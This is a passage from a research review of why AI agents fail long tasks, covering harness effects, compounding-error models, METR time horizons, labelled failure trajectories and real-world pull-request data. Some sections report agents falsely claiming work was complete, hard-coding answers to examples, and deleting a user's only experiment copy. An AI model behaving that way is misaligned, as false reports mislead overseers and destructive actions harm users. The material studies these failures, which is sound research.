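Scores also vary between runs of the same setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run they picked. Deng and colleagues saw a difference of about three points when they moved GPT 5.3-Codex between harnesses, which is within that range.

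In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) therefore compared swapping the harness with rerunning the same setup. They ran seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun flipped 13% of tasks between pass and fail. Swapping the harness also flipped 13%, and swapping the model flipped 26%.

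A difference in scores is due to the harness if it has the same direction with every model, and to the combination of harness and model if its direction depends on the model. By that test, most of the large differences that Liu and Han found are due to the combination. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on 445 tasks. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hard tasks, although the two were less than two points apart on the larger set.

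The Qwen deficit probably arises because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response hits the length limit, and OpenCode does not. Hitting the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's runs, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit increased OpenCode's passes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 of 146 runs, though chance could still explain the gain.

Results on other benchmarks are similar. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. Differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in results, those between models 2.7% and those between harnesses 0.3%. The remaining 65% or so came from randomness and from particular combinations of task, model and harness. The models' share would be larger if the three differed more in ability.

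*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested agents on chains of requests in which they keep building on their own code. None of the four models succeeded more often in any of the three alternative harnesses than in mini-SWE-agent. One model, GLM-5.3-Flash, caused regressions in 26% of chains in mini-SWE-agent and in 36% to 62% in the alternatives.

Harnesses with similar scores can still fail in different ways. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses and found that each harness had a typical failure that occurred with both models. In OpenCode, for instance, agents tended to idle until time ran out, while in OpenHands they tended to use up their turns or fail at verification. Costs can also differ. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest, with no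 detectable gain in solved tasks.

Lewis measured the clearest effect of a harness on scores. All four models improved when the harness freed space in a small context. Liu and Han mostly tested models that already had enough space. This suggests that a harness matters most when it determines whether a run can continue, and much less when the model can finish its work with every harness.

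## Mathematical models of how errors add up over a long task

An agent's success rate would fall as tasks got longer even if its tools, harness and earlier work never hindered it, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Mathematical models of this decline provide a baseline for judging whether long tasks cause additional failures.

### The compounding formula

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and can't recover from a mistake. It completes two steps with probability p × p, and n steps with probability pⁿ. To find the length at which its success rate is s, set pⁿ = s and take logarithms:

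n × ln(p) = ln(s)

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 69 steps (ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005). At 99.5% accuracy, the length rises to about 138 steps. It doubles because the error rate is halved. Requiring a 90% success rate reduces the length at 99% accuracy to about ten steps.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. If successive models have step accuracies of 99%, 99.5% and 99.75%, the second improvement is half the size of the first, but both improvements double the length of task the model can complete.

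Both of the formula's assumptions are doubtful for real agents. A coding agent can run its tests and repair a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than the formula predicts. Accuracy can also change during a task, a possibility that Sinha and colleagues tested.

### A running total

Their experiment separates planning (deciding which steps to take) from execution (carrying them out). The model receives a list of 100 common words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57. The model gets all the knowledge it needs from the list and the plan from the words it receives, so it only has to carry out the steps.

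All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. The best, Qwen3-32B, still had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns. Accuracy stayed close to perfect when the models only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of them, so the difficulty was keeping the total up to date.

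A wrong total carries over to every later turn, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each addition separately. If the total is already 10 too high and the model adds the next number correctly, that turn counts as correct. Accuracy by this measure also fell over later turns, which means the models were making new mistakes more often.

Accuracy could fall over a long task because the conversation gets longer or because it contains the model's earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was fully correct, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 remained nearly perfect, but smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. In both large and small models, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an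 effect the researchers call self-conditioning. The resulting errors are interaction failures in the strict sense, because the model could do the same addition after a correct history.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because training taught them to aim for a correct result rather than continue a pattern, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the conversation. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 additions.

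Most of the recent agents in the benchmarks above use reasoning models, so this kind of self-conditioning probably explains few of their failures. Sinha and colleagues looked for it in annotated failures from three older agent benchmarks and found similar behaviour in roughly 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark. In many of these cases, the agent repeated an action that had already failed. It may have been copying its earlier mistakes, or it may not have found another approach.

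### A few very hard steps

A later experiment found that errors can be concentrated in a few steps, whereas the compounding formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested four reasoning models on a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. With 13 pieces on each side, the solution takes 195 moves. The models received the winning strategy, so the puzzle again tested execution.

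Most moves had an error rate near zero, but on larger versions of the puzzle o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Different models struggled with largely different moves. A few error-prone moves lower the chance of solving the whole puzzle more than the average accuracy suggests. If 190 of the 195 moves never fail and the other five each fail half the time, the average accuracy is 98.7%. The compounding formula then gives about an 8% chance of solving the puzzle, but the true chance is about 3% (0.5⁵).

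Asking the model for each move in a fresh conversation that shows only the current position prevents earlier mistakes from influencing it. But o4-mini never solved the 13-piece puzzle this way, even with a vote among repeated answers, because it kept giving the same wrong answers on the hard moves. When answers disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model predict eight moves at a time from the current and previous positions, and took a vote among the overlapping predictions. Its success rate rose to 76%.

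GPT-5.2 could also solve some hard moves partway through a sequence that it failed when the sequence began with them. So earlier steps can help a model when they are correct, as well as hurt it when they are wrong.

### Do agents have a half-life?

The compounding formula requires a count of steps, which is hard to define for real work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with the minutes a human would need. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of those minutes, much as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. If the agent's 50% time horizon is T, its success rate on a task that takes a human time t is

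success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete half of two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and a sixteenth of eight-hour tasks. Ord found that this pattern fitted METR's data on research-engineering tasks well, and suggested that agents might fail long tasks because these consist of many subtasks, and failing any one of them can end the attempt.

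In February 2026, after a re-analysis of METR's data, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that the failure rate is probably not constant. The re-analysis added a second parameter, k:

success rate = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

This is the original half-life model when k = 1, and the failure rate falls as tasks get longer when k is below 1. The value of k was below 1 for all the AI models, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. If an agent and a person had the same 50% horizon, the person would therefore do better on much longer tasks and worse on much shorter ones.

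Another alternative does without subtasks altogether. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats an attempt like a chess match between the agent and the task, in which a task that takes people longer is a stronger opponent. In the simplest version, the success rate is T / (T + t). For an agent with a two-hour horizon, the three models predict:

| Human time for the task | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | Bradley–Terry score |
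|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 84% | 74% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The last two columns are almost the same for long tasks, although one model describes failures that build up over time and the other describes tasks that are harder from the start. A curve of success against task length therefore can't show which explanation is right.

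Repeated runs of the same task are a better test of whether the failure rate is constant and the same for every task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Under that assumption, it would have had a 40% to 63% chance of success on each task of 90 minutes to three hours. Over six runs, METR's usual number, it would have succeeded every time or failed every time on at most 7% of those tasks. It actually did so on about two thirds of them. Much of the decline in success with task length must therefore come from a growing share of tasks that the agent can't do.

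Such a mixture could also explain why k is below 1. When tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, the easy ones keep the average success rate up at long durations, even if the failure rate within each task is constant. So the low k doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a run. METR's data, as Nguyen and Fithian describe them, record whether each run succeeded and how long the task takes a human, but not when the agent went wrong.

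The models' estimates also differ greatly at very high reliability. According to Ord, the version with k gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and the data can't show which is right. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

### METR's latest estimates

Using its enlarged task set, METR (2026) estimated that 50% horizons had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, compared with 165 days on the old set. If the failure rate per minute of human work were constant throughout a task, each doubling would mean that this rate had halved.

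The estimates for individual models are much less certain. *How to game the METR plot* objects that progress in 2025 was mostly at horizons of one to four hours, where METR's original set had only 14 tasks. Later, the estimates were weakest for longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

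METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment et al.) covers far longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

The update also includes work that depends on judgement. In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

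### Predicting success on an eight-step task

Multi-step SWE, the benchmark of coding tasks that build on the agent's own code, records every step, which allows a direct test of the assumption that each step has the same, independent chance of success. The nine models tested passed 35% of steps on average, and the median task has eight steps. If every step had an independent 35% chance, agents would solve an eight-step task 0.02% of the time (0.35⁸). They actually solved 8.7% of all tasks on average.

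A two-state chain improves the prediction by letting the chance of passing depend on whether the agent passed the previous step. Zeng and colleagues report that agents passed 40.7% of steps in the first fifth of a task, which can stand in for the first step, and 70.2% of steps that followed a pass. The chance of passing all eight is then

0.407 × 0.702⁷ ≈ 0.034

or 3.4%, still well below the actual rate.

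The chain underestimates success because it predicts each step from only the one before. An agent that has passed five steps in a row is probably working on a task that suits it, so its chance of passing the sixth should be higher than after a single pass. To reach 8.7% success over eight steps, agents would need to pass about 80% of the steps that follow an unbroken run of passes.

The earlier example of easy and hard tasks produces such an increase. There, 38% of runs are on easy tasks, with an 80% chance of passing each step, and the rest are on hard tasks, with a 7% chance. The pass rate on the next step is 71% after one pass and 79% after two, because almost all the runs that pass twice are on easy tasks. No step affects the next, yet the predicted success rate over eight steps is 6.4%.

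| Assumption | Prediction for eight steps | Prediction for the real mix of 5 to 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Every step has the same 35% chance | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| The chance depends on the previous step | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Tasks are either easy or hard | 6.4% | 7.1% |

The mixture comes closest to the actual 8.7%, even though its numbers were chosen to match pass rates for steps, not whole tasks. Real tasks vary across more than two levels, which could explain the rest of the gap.

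Differences between models explain little of the gap between predicted and actual success rates, which remains large within a single model. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of its steps. If those steps were independent, it would pass eight in a row 1.1% of the time, but it solved 18.5% of tasks. Success rates differ much more between types of task than between models. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 45.8% of the optimisation tasks and 1.3% of the version upgrades.

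Inherited failures may also contribute to the error in the first prediction, because they lower the average pass rate for steps without reducing the number of solved tasks. The mixture's good fit therefore doesn't rule out inherited failures.

### When a fall with length is evidence of interaction

A lower success rate on longer tasks is evidence of interaction between steps only when it is below the rate expected from the steps' success rates in isolation. Pushkin and Abbé use the term "compositionality gap" for the difference between an agent's success rate on a whole task and the product of its success rates on the separate parts.

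Predicting how often an agent will complete tasks requires each step's own success rate, measured from a correct starting point. Researchers should multiply the rates within each task and then average over tasks, because averaging first can make the prediction too high or too low. Suppose every task has one step that the agent always passes and one that it passes half the time. The average success rate per step is 75%, which predicts that the agent will complete 56% of tasks (0.75²). It actually completes 50%, and the difference could be mistaken for an interaction failure.

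If half the tasks have two easy steps and the other half have two hard ones, the average success rate per step is still 75%, but the agent completes 62.5% of tasks. Squaring the average gives an estimate of only 56.25%. A loss of six points from interaction between steps could go unnoticed, because it would bring the completion rate down to about that estimate.

Even a correct calculation can miss interaction failures when the agent repairs some of its mistakes or benefits from a correct history, because both raise its success rate and can offset the failures. The running-total experiment does show a shortfall, because models that could do the separate operations almost perfectly failed within a few turns. METR's time horizons and the published Multi-step SWE results cannot establish a shortfall because they don't include success rates for isolated steps.

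## What the step-by-step records of failed runs show

A final grade shows that a run failed. The trajectory, the step-by-step record of the run, can also show which action went wrong, whether the agent noticed, and what it told the user afterwards. Several research groups have labelled thousands of trajectories to find out where and why agents fail. Their labels suggest causes but can't confirm them, because a trajectory doesn't show how the run would have ended if the agent had acted differently at one step.

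### Tasks made longer on purpose

HORIZON is the benchmark for which Wang and colleagues defined the intrinsic horizon. It starts from short tasks and lengthens them in two ways. Depth extension inserts steps that the agent can't skip, such as permission checks, and breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one. The tasks involve websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 3,132 runs, of which 1,995 failed. A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories:

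| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | A database column gets a new name, but the agent keeps using the old one |
| Instruction | Told to put a block in a bowl of a different colour, the agent picks a matching bowl |
| False assumption | The agent assumes that every table records a creation date |
| Planning error | The agent deletes a backup before the data transfer is complete |
| Catastrophic forgetting | The agent is told to buy only new products and later adds a renewed one, though the rule is still in its context |
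| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, which inflates every later total |
| Memory limitation | The agent loses figures it read earlier because they no longer fit in its context |

Success fell in every domain as tasks got longer, and Wang and colleagues describe a sharp collapse beyond a certain length. However, joining tasks lowers the success rate even if the tasks don't affect one another, as the compounding formula shows. The choice of tasks probably added to the fall, because the researchers built the longer website and operating system tasks from short ones that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run, and some of those successes may have been lucky.

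The robot tasks are better evidence of interaction. GPT-5-mini completed 92.6% of the shortest ones, then 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% at the next three levels. If each level had added one independent task of the same difficulty, the rates would have been about 86%, 79% and 74%. In one run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that still held the first. But the added tasks may have been harder, and the figures are consistent with only nine tasks per level. The success rate on each added task alone would be needed for a firm conclusion.

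Wang and colleagues also conclude that planning errors and forgetting become dominant as tasks get longer. They count failures by domain and by model, not by task length, so their counts can't show such a shift. In these counts, planning errors make up about 57% of all failures, while catastrophic forgetting and false assumptions together make up only about 3%. Another of their charts implies a larger share for those two combined, but still far less than for planning errors.

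History error accumulation, the category closest to an inherited failure, accounts for only one run. The low count may result from the labelling method. For their published examples, Wang and colleagues chose the nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong, and considered accumulated errors only after ruling out three other categories. If the model that sorted the failures followed the same rule, it would have missed many inherited errors.

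The mix of failures also depends on the model. On operating-system tasks, planning errors and memory limitations made up 82% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while environment and instruction errors made up 68% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

### The first mistake in a run

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the first mistake in each of 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, 565 from SWE-bench and its variants, and 102 from BixBench, a test of biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the mistake, and a third settled disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent made a decision (rather than only reading something), the decision was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and it led away from a solution.

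The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs, and agents still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In the others, more mistakes often followed. In software engineering, 40% of steps after a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of steps after a correct one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 58% and 5%. A mixture of easy and hard tasks could explain much of this difference, as it could for the passed and failed steps in Multi-step SWE.

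A language model also judged whether each mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. The share that followed from earlier mistakes rose from 42% in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes, while errors of reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes. Counting every mistake equally would therefore exaggerate the importance of invalid commands, many of which result from an earlier wrong belief.

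In 588 runs, or 43% of all failures, the annotators found no single first mistake. Rahman and colleagues say that these failures build up gradually. Their definition of a mistake may also explain some of them. In the equipment example from World of Workflows, a hidden program lowered the user's clearance after the agent's first assignment. The agent's second assignment was reasonable given what it knew, so it would not count as a mistake, although the run failed.

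Agents recovered from a first mistake in 72% of software engineering runs but only 19% of terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, since a failing software test can expose an error the agent overlooked. Within each domain, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about as often as those that didn't (76% for both in software engineering, and 18% versus 16% in terminal tasks). The terminal tasks may also have been harder, and Rahman and colleagues consider the recovery results preliminary.

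Some successful runs contained serious mistakes. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The verifier still scored the task as solved. Depending on which model judged the records, between 3 and 14 solved runs included an irreversible, destructive action.

### Correct code that the agent later loses

A coding agent can also find the right code, edit it, and still submit a wrong repair. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 coding runs with the developers' patches to check whether each agent had opened the right files, read the right functions and edited them.

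In the SWE-agent harness, the five stronger models edited at least half of the right functions in 65% to 69% of their failed runs on SWE-bench Verified, so finding the code was not the main obstacle. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four programming languages, the share was only 21% to 33%, and most failures came from not finding or reading the right code.

Kim and colleagues then classified 914 SWE-bench failures in which the agent had edited the right functions. They attributed 39.7% to "coherence collapse", in which the agent abandoned or overwrote its own progress. In 266 of these runs, the agent edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final patch. In the other 97, the agent overwrote or damaged an earlier edit that shared more than half of its text with the developers' patch.

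An edit that resembles the developers' patch can still be wrong, so most of the 97 are not known to be lost solutions. A closer comparison found 5 edits identical to the developers' patch and 25 nearly identical. In the five runs with identical edits, about 0.5% of the 914 failures, the agent solved the task and then undid its own solution.

Coherence collapse accounted for 22% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest quarter. Almost all of the increase came from repeated editing, while agents overwrote nearly correct edits about equally often in short and long runs. A hard task can lead to both more edits and a longer run, so the trend doesn't show that length itself causes coherence collapse.

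### Why one root cause is hard to assign

The same behaviour can fit several explanations. In one HORIZON web task, the agent had to look at a shop's video games section and report the total of a customer's latest cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, but left the page without reporting it and kept going back and forth until it reached the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues labelled this run history error accumulation, but described a very similar run as a failure to remember the total. A reader could also call either run a planning error, since the agent could have reported the total as soon as it found it.

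Agreement between labellers depends on how specific the labels are. The table gives Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Study | Question | Labellers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Does the run contain a mistake? | two people | 0.77 |
| | Which step is the first mistake? | two people | 0.73 |
| | Which of 10 families does the mistake belong to? | two models | 0.66 |
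| | Is the mistake new or inherited? | two models | 0.64 |
| | Which of 88 exact types is it? | two models | 0.30 |
| Kim and colleagues | Which of three broad classes does the failure belong to? | two labellers with a fixed rule | 0.80 |
| | Which of six classes? | two labellers with a fixed rule | 0.68 |
| HORIZON | Which of seven categories? | two people | 0.61 |
| | Which of seven categories? | a model and one person | 0.84 |

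The 0.84 for HORIZON shows only that the model could reproduce one expert's judgements, and a second expert agreed with the first much less often than the model did. Both HORIZON comparisons also used only 40 runs, too few to test the rarer categories properly. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, both models came from Google's Gemini family, so they may have made some of the same errors.

Models are much worse at finding the first mistake without help. Rahman and colleagues tested six, and none found the exact step in more than 27% of failed software engineering runs or 32% of failed terminal runs. Their guesses were often close. For example, GPT-5.5 found the exact step in 22% of the software engineering runs and came within three steps in 49%.

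Even if everyone agreed on which mistake came first in a run, that would not prove it caused the failure. Suppose an agent uses an old exchange rate at step 5 and emails the wrong team at step 20, and either error is enough to fail the task. The first mistake is at step 5, but correcting it alone would not prevent the failure.

Replaying the run would be a better test. Researchers could restore the environment to the moment before the suspected mistake, then let the agent continue 20 times with that step corrected and 20 times with the mistake left in. If it succeeded 15 times with the correction and 3 times without it, the mistake would account for a large part of the failure.

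### Does acting on the diagnosis help?

Rahman and colleagues used their labels to train Scout, a small model that judges each step of a run. They had Scout choose the best of several finished runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate to 90.2%, from 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached only 84.3% when it chose from the same runs, so the training seems to have helped. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout reached 78.0%, only 1.2 percentage points above the best single agent in the comparison.

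Scout ranked the runs by the estimated probability that each was correct, and no agent received information about where it had gone wrong, so these gains don't show that locating a mistake helps an agent repair it. Choosing among runs also requires doing the whole task several times. That is practical for code in a container, but not for refunding a customer, because each run would issue another refund.

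Kim and colleagues propose saving an agent's intermediate edits so that later changes can't destroy a good one. They resubmitted the five edits that matched the developers' patches, and all five passed. This confirms that the agents had found working solutions, but a patch identical to the developers' should pass anyway. In practice, the harness would also need a way to select which saved version to restore without access to the hidden tests.

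In another experiment, whenever GPT-5 opened a file that the developers' patch changes, the harness confirmed that the file was relevant. The success rate rose from 66.0% to 70.6%, but this method requires knowing the answer in advance. A practical version confirmed a file's relevance when at least three of six other models had opened it. The success rate rose to 69.0%. GPT-5 solved 39 tasks it had failed without the help and failed 24 it had solved, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.08).

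This experiment addresses a different problem from coherence collapse. The message helps an agent recognise the right file, whereas most of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench occurred after it had found and edited the right functions. A more relevant test would be to warn the agent when it was about to overwrite a good edit.

### Reports that the work is done

An agent's final report can be wrong because the agent missed a problem or saw it and left it out, and the step-by-step record can help show which happened. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to create, extend or improve other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. They compared the coding agents' final reports with the records of their runs, including the feedback the agents had received on their work.

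Those records contradicted a claim of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly created agents and 3 of 19 reports on improved agents, or about 15% overall. They did not contradict any report of partial failure. AI agents proposed the labels, and the researchers reviewed them.

For this rate, AgentSWE counts only claims that conflict with evidence in the agent's own records. The rate is therefore not comparable with the 52% of failed steps reported as complete in Multi-step SWE, or the 31% of supposedly finished requirements that failed their tests in SWE-CoWork. Those two figures include every claim that the hidden tests disproved, even if the agent had no sign of a problem.

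Many false reports may therefore be honest mistakes. The coding agent could see each new agent's scores on two example cases before the researchers tested that new agent on six hidden ones. Eleven of the new agents scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. A coding agent that saw only the high score had some reason to think it had finished. But passing two examples is weak evidence, and one of the eleven agents had been programmed with the answers to both.

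Some of the agents that the coding agents delivered also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 runs where the coding agent delivered an extended version of an existing agent, the extended agent reported results that its own logs or data contradicted. One documentation agent left four of its five required kinds of output empty on every hidden case but reported that its work was complete.

OpenAI has tested whether agents mention what blocked their work, such as a missing file. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception".

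An instruction to report obstacles can help only if the agent has some sign of them, such as an error message about a missing file. In the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, telling agents never to invent a value did not help when a tool returned only part of the data without indicating that any was missing.

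## Evidence from agents in real use

Outside benchmarks, researchers assess an agent's work by what people did with it, such as whether a project accepted it or a developer asked for changes, because there are no hidden tests to check whether it is correct. The tasks are real, but people's reactions also depend on things other than the agent, such as how busy a reviewer was.

### Which contributions projects accept

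On GitHub, a developer proposes a change by opening a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them.

The merge rate varied by type of change. The table shows the three types with the highest rates and the two with the lowest, and gives separate figures for the two agents that opened the most pull requests.

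| Type of change | All five agents | OpenAI Codex | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% | 92% | 61% |
| Automatic checks | 79% | 86% | 63% |
| Build settings | 74% | 87% | 50% |
| Bug fixes | 64% | 82% | 42% |
| Performance | 55% | 68% | 27% |

Codex wrote about two thirds of the documentation changes but just over half of the bug fixes, which makes bug fixes look worse in the combined column. If the documentation changes had come from the same mix of agents as the bug fixes, maintainers would have merged about 80% of them. The mix of agents therefore explains only about 4 points of the 20-percentage-point gap in merge rates between the two types.

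Maintainers merged 82.6% of Codex's pull requests and 43.0% of Copilot's, but this gap is harder to interpret because people may use the two agents for different projects. An agent whose user checks the code before opening a pull request will also have fewer rejections than one that opens the request before its user has checked the code. The study has no human-written pull requests for comparison.

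Unmerged pull requests tended to be larger and to fail more of the project's automatic checks. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. Larger changes may go unmerged because they give an agent more chances to make a mistake or because they take longer to review, so this pattern doesn't show that agents fail more often on longer work.

Ehsani and colleagues also read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests to find out why maintainers had turned them down. Of these, 562 were still available:

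| Main reason for rejection | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed build or tests | 99 | 18% |
| Unwanted feature or other poor fit with the project | 46 | 8% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Ignored instructions or licence problems | 13 | 2% |

Only 24% of the rejections had a recorded fault in the code. The true share could be higher, because nobody properly examined the largest group. The researchers also balanced the sample across the five agents, but most rejected pull requests came from Codex, Copilot and Devin, so these shares don't describe rejected pull requests as a whole.

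Most benchmarks can't detect duplicates, because nobody else is working on the assigned task. Some duplicates may be harmless, for instance if a developer ran several attempts and kept one. Only nine rejections were attributed to an agent repeatedly misunderstanding or ignoring a reviewer's instructions, the failure most like losing track during a long exchange.

In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) spent about 100 hours reading 326 bug fixes that maintainers had closed without merging, and found 12 reasons the fixes were not merged.

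Maintainers also may not merge a change that passes their tests. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an older model passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of issues, but none of the patches METR then reviewed by hand was ready to merge.

### What developers keep and correct

A pull request shows the finished change but not the conversation that produced it. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from 589 users and more than 700 public projects between January and September 2026. The developers had opted in to a tool that records each session and identifies which committed lines (those saved to the project's history) came from the agent. Claude Code accounts for about 69% of the sessions.

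A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. In a sample of 100 sessions, human raters scored 88 at 50 or higher, so the model's overall figure seems about right, although the raters often disagreed on the exact score.

The sample misses some of the worst failures because the tool does not save a session if the developer abandons the agent's work entirely. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall from 73.2 to 58.6.

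About 59% of the lines agents wrote ended up in a commit. Developers deleted most of the others, and in a check of 100 deletions, 92 did not reappear in any form. The committed share was 44% in the first release of the data in April. Agents may have improved since then, but by September the data also covered more than three times as many projects, and Claude Code's share of the sessions had fallen from 85%.

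Users interrupted the agent or pushed back on its work in about half of their prompts to Claude Code. In one session, an agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it was still broken. The figure shows that people steer agents closely, but it is not an error rate, because the count also includes users who changed their minds, for example by telling the agent to skip the tests after all. The small model that labelled the prompts could tell pushback from an ordinary prompt in only 79 of 100 test cases.

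Half of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between prompts, ended within about 20 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Users could often correct a mistake before their next request built on it. In FeatureArc, by contrast, the agent never learns whether it has passed a stage. This difference may help explain why most real sessions can go fairly well even though agents fail most long chains in benchmarks.

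Users don't notice every defect. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on code before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines when agents had written almost all the code, and 0.12 when people had written all of it. However, the projects in the two groups may differ, and a third of the warnings came from a single rule about how projects refer to outside build tools.

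### A company's records of delegated work

AI companies can also study the tasks that their own employees hand to agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
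| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The times are estimates of how much work a person would have needed, not measurements like METR's. It can also be hard to tell whether a task succeeded. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes from its success charts, according to The Rundown AI.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 20 of 100 tasks have uncertain outcomes and that agents completed 46% of the other 80, or about 37 tasks. The success rate over all 100 could then be anywhere from about 37% to 57%.

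Success rates also depend on whether they include tasks completed with human help. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September report needed human intervention, so for tasks of that length, a rate that included assisted successes would be more than twice as high as one that excluded them.

Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) contrasts the same two figures. The gap between them is 54 points, while the two time bands differed by only 11 points in October. The type of work therefore seems to matter much more than this difference in length.

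Part of the spread may come from how much the steps in each job depend on each other. An agent that monitors a training run mostly has to read measurements and recognise problems, and missing one reading doesn't necessarily affect the next. Serving code has to work with the rest of a large system, so a mistake in one part can break others. But serving code may also be harder at every step, and the overall success rates don't distinguish between the two explanations.

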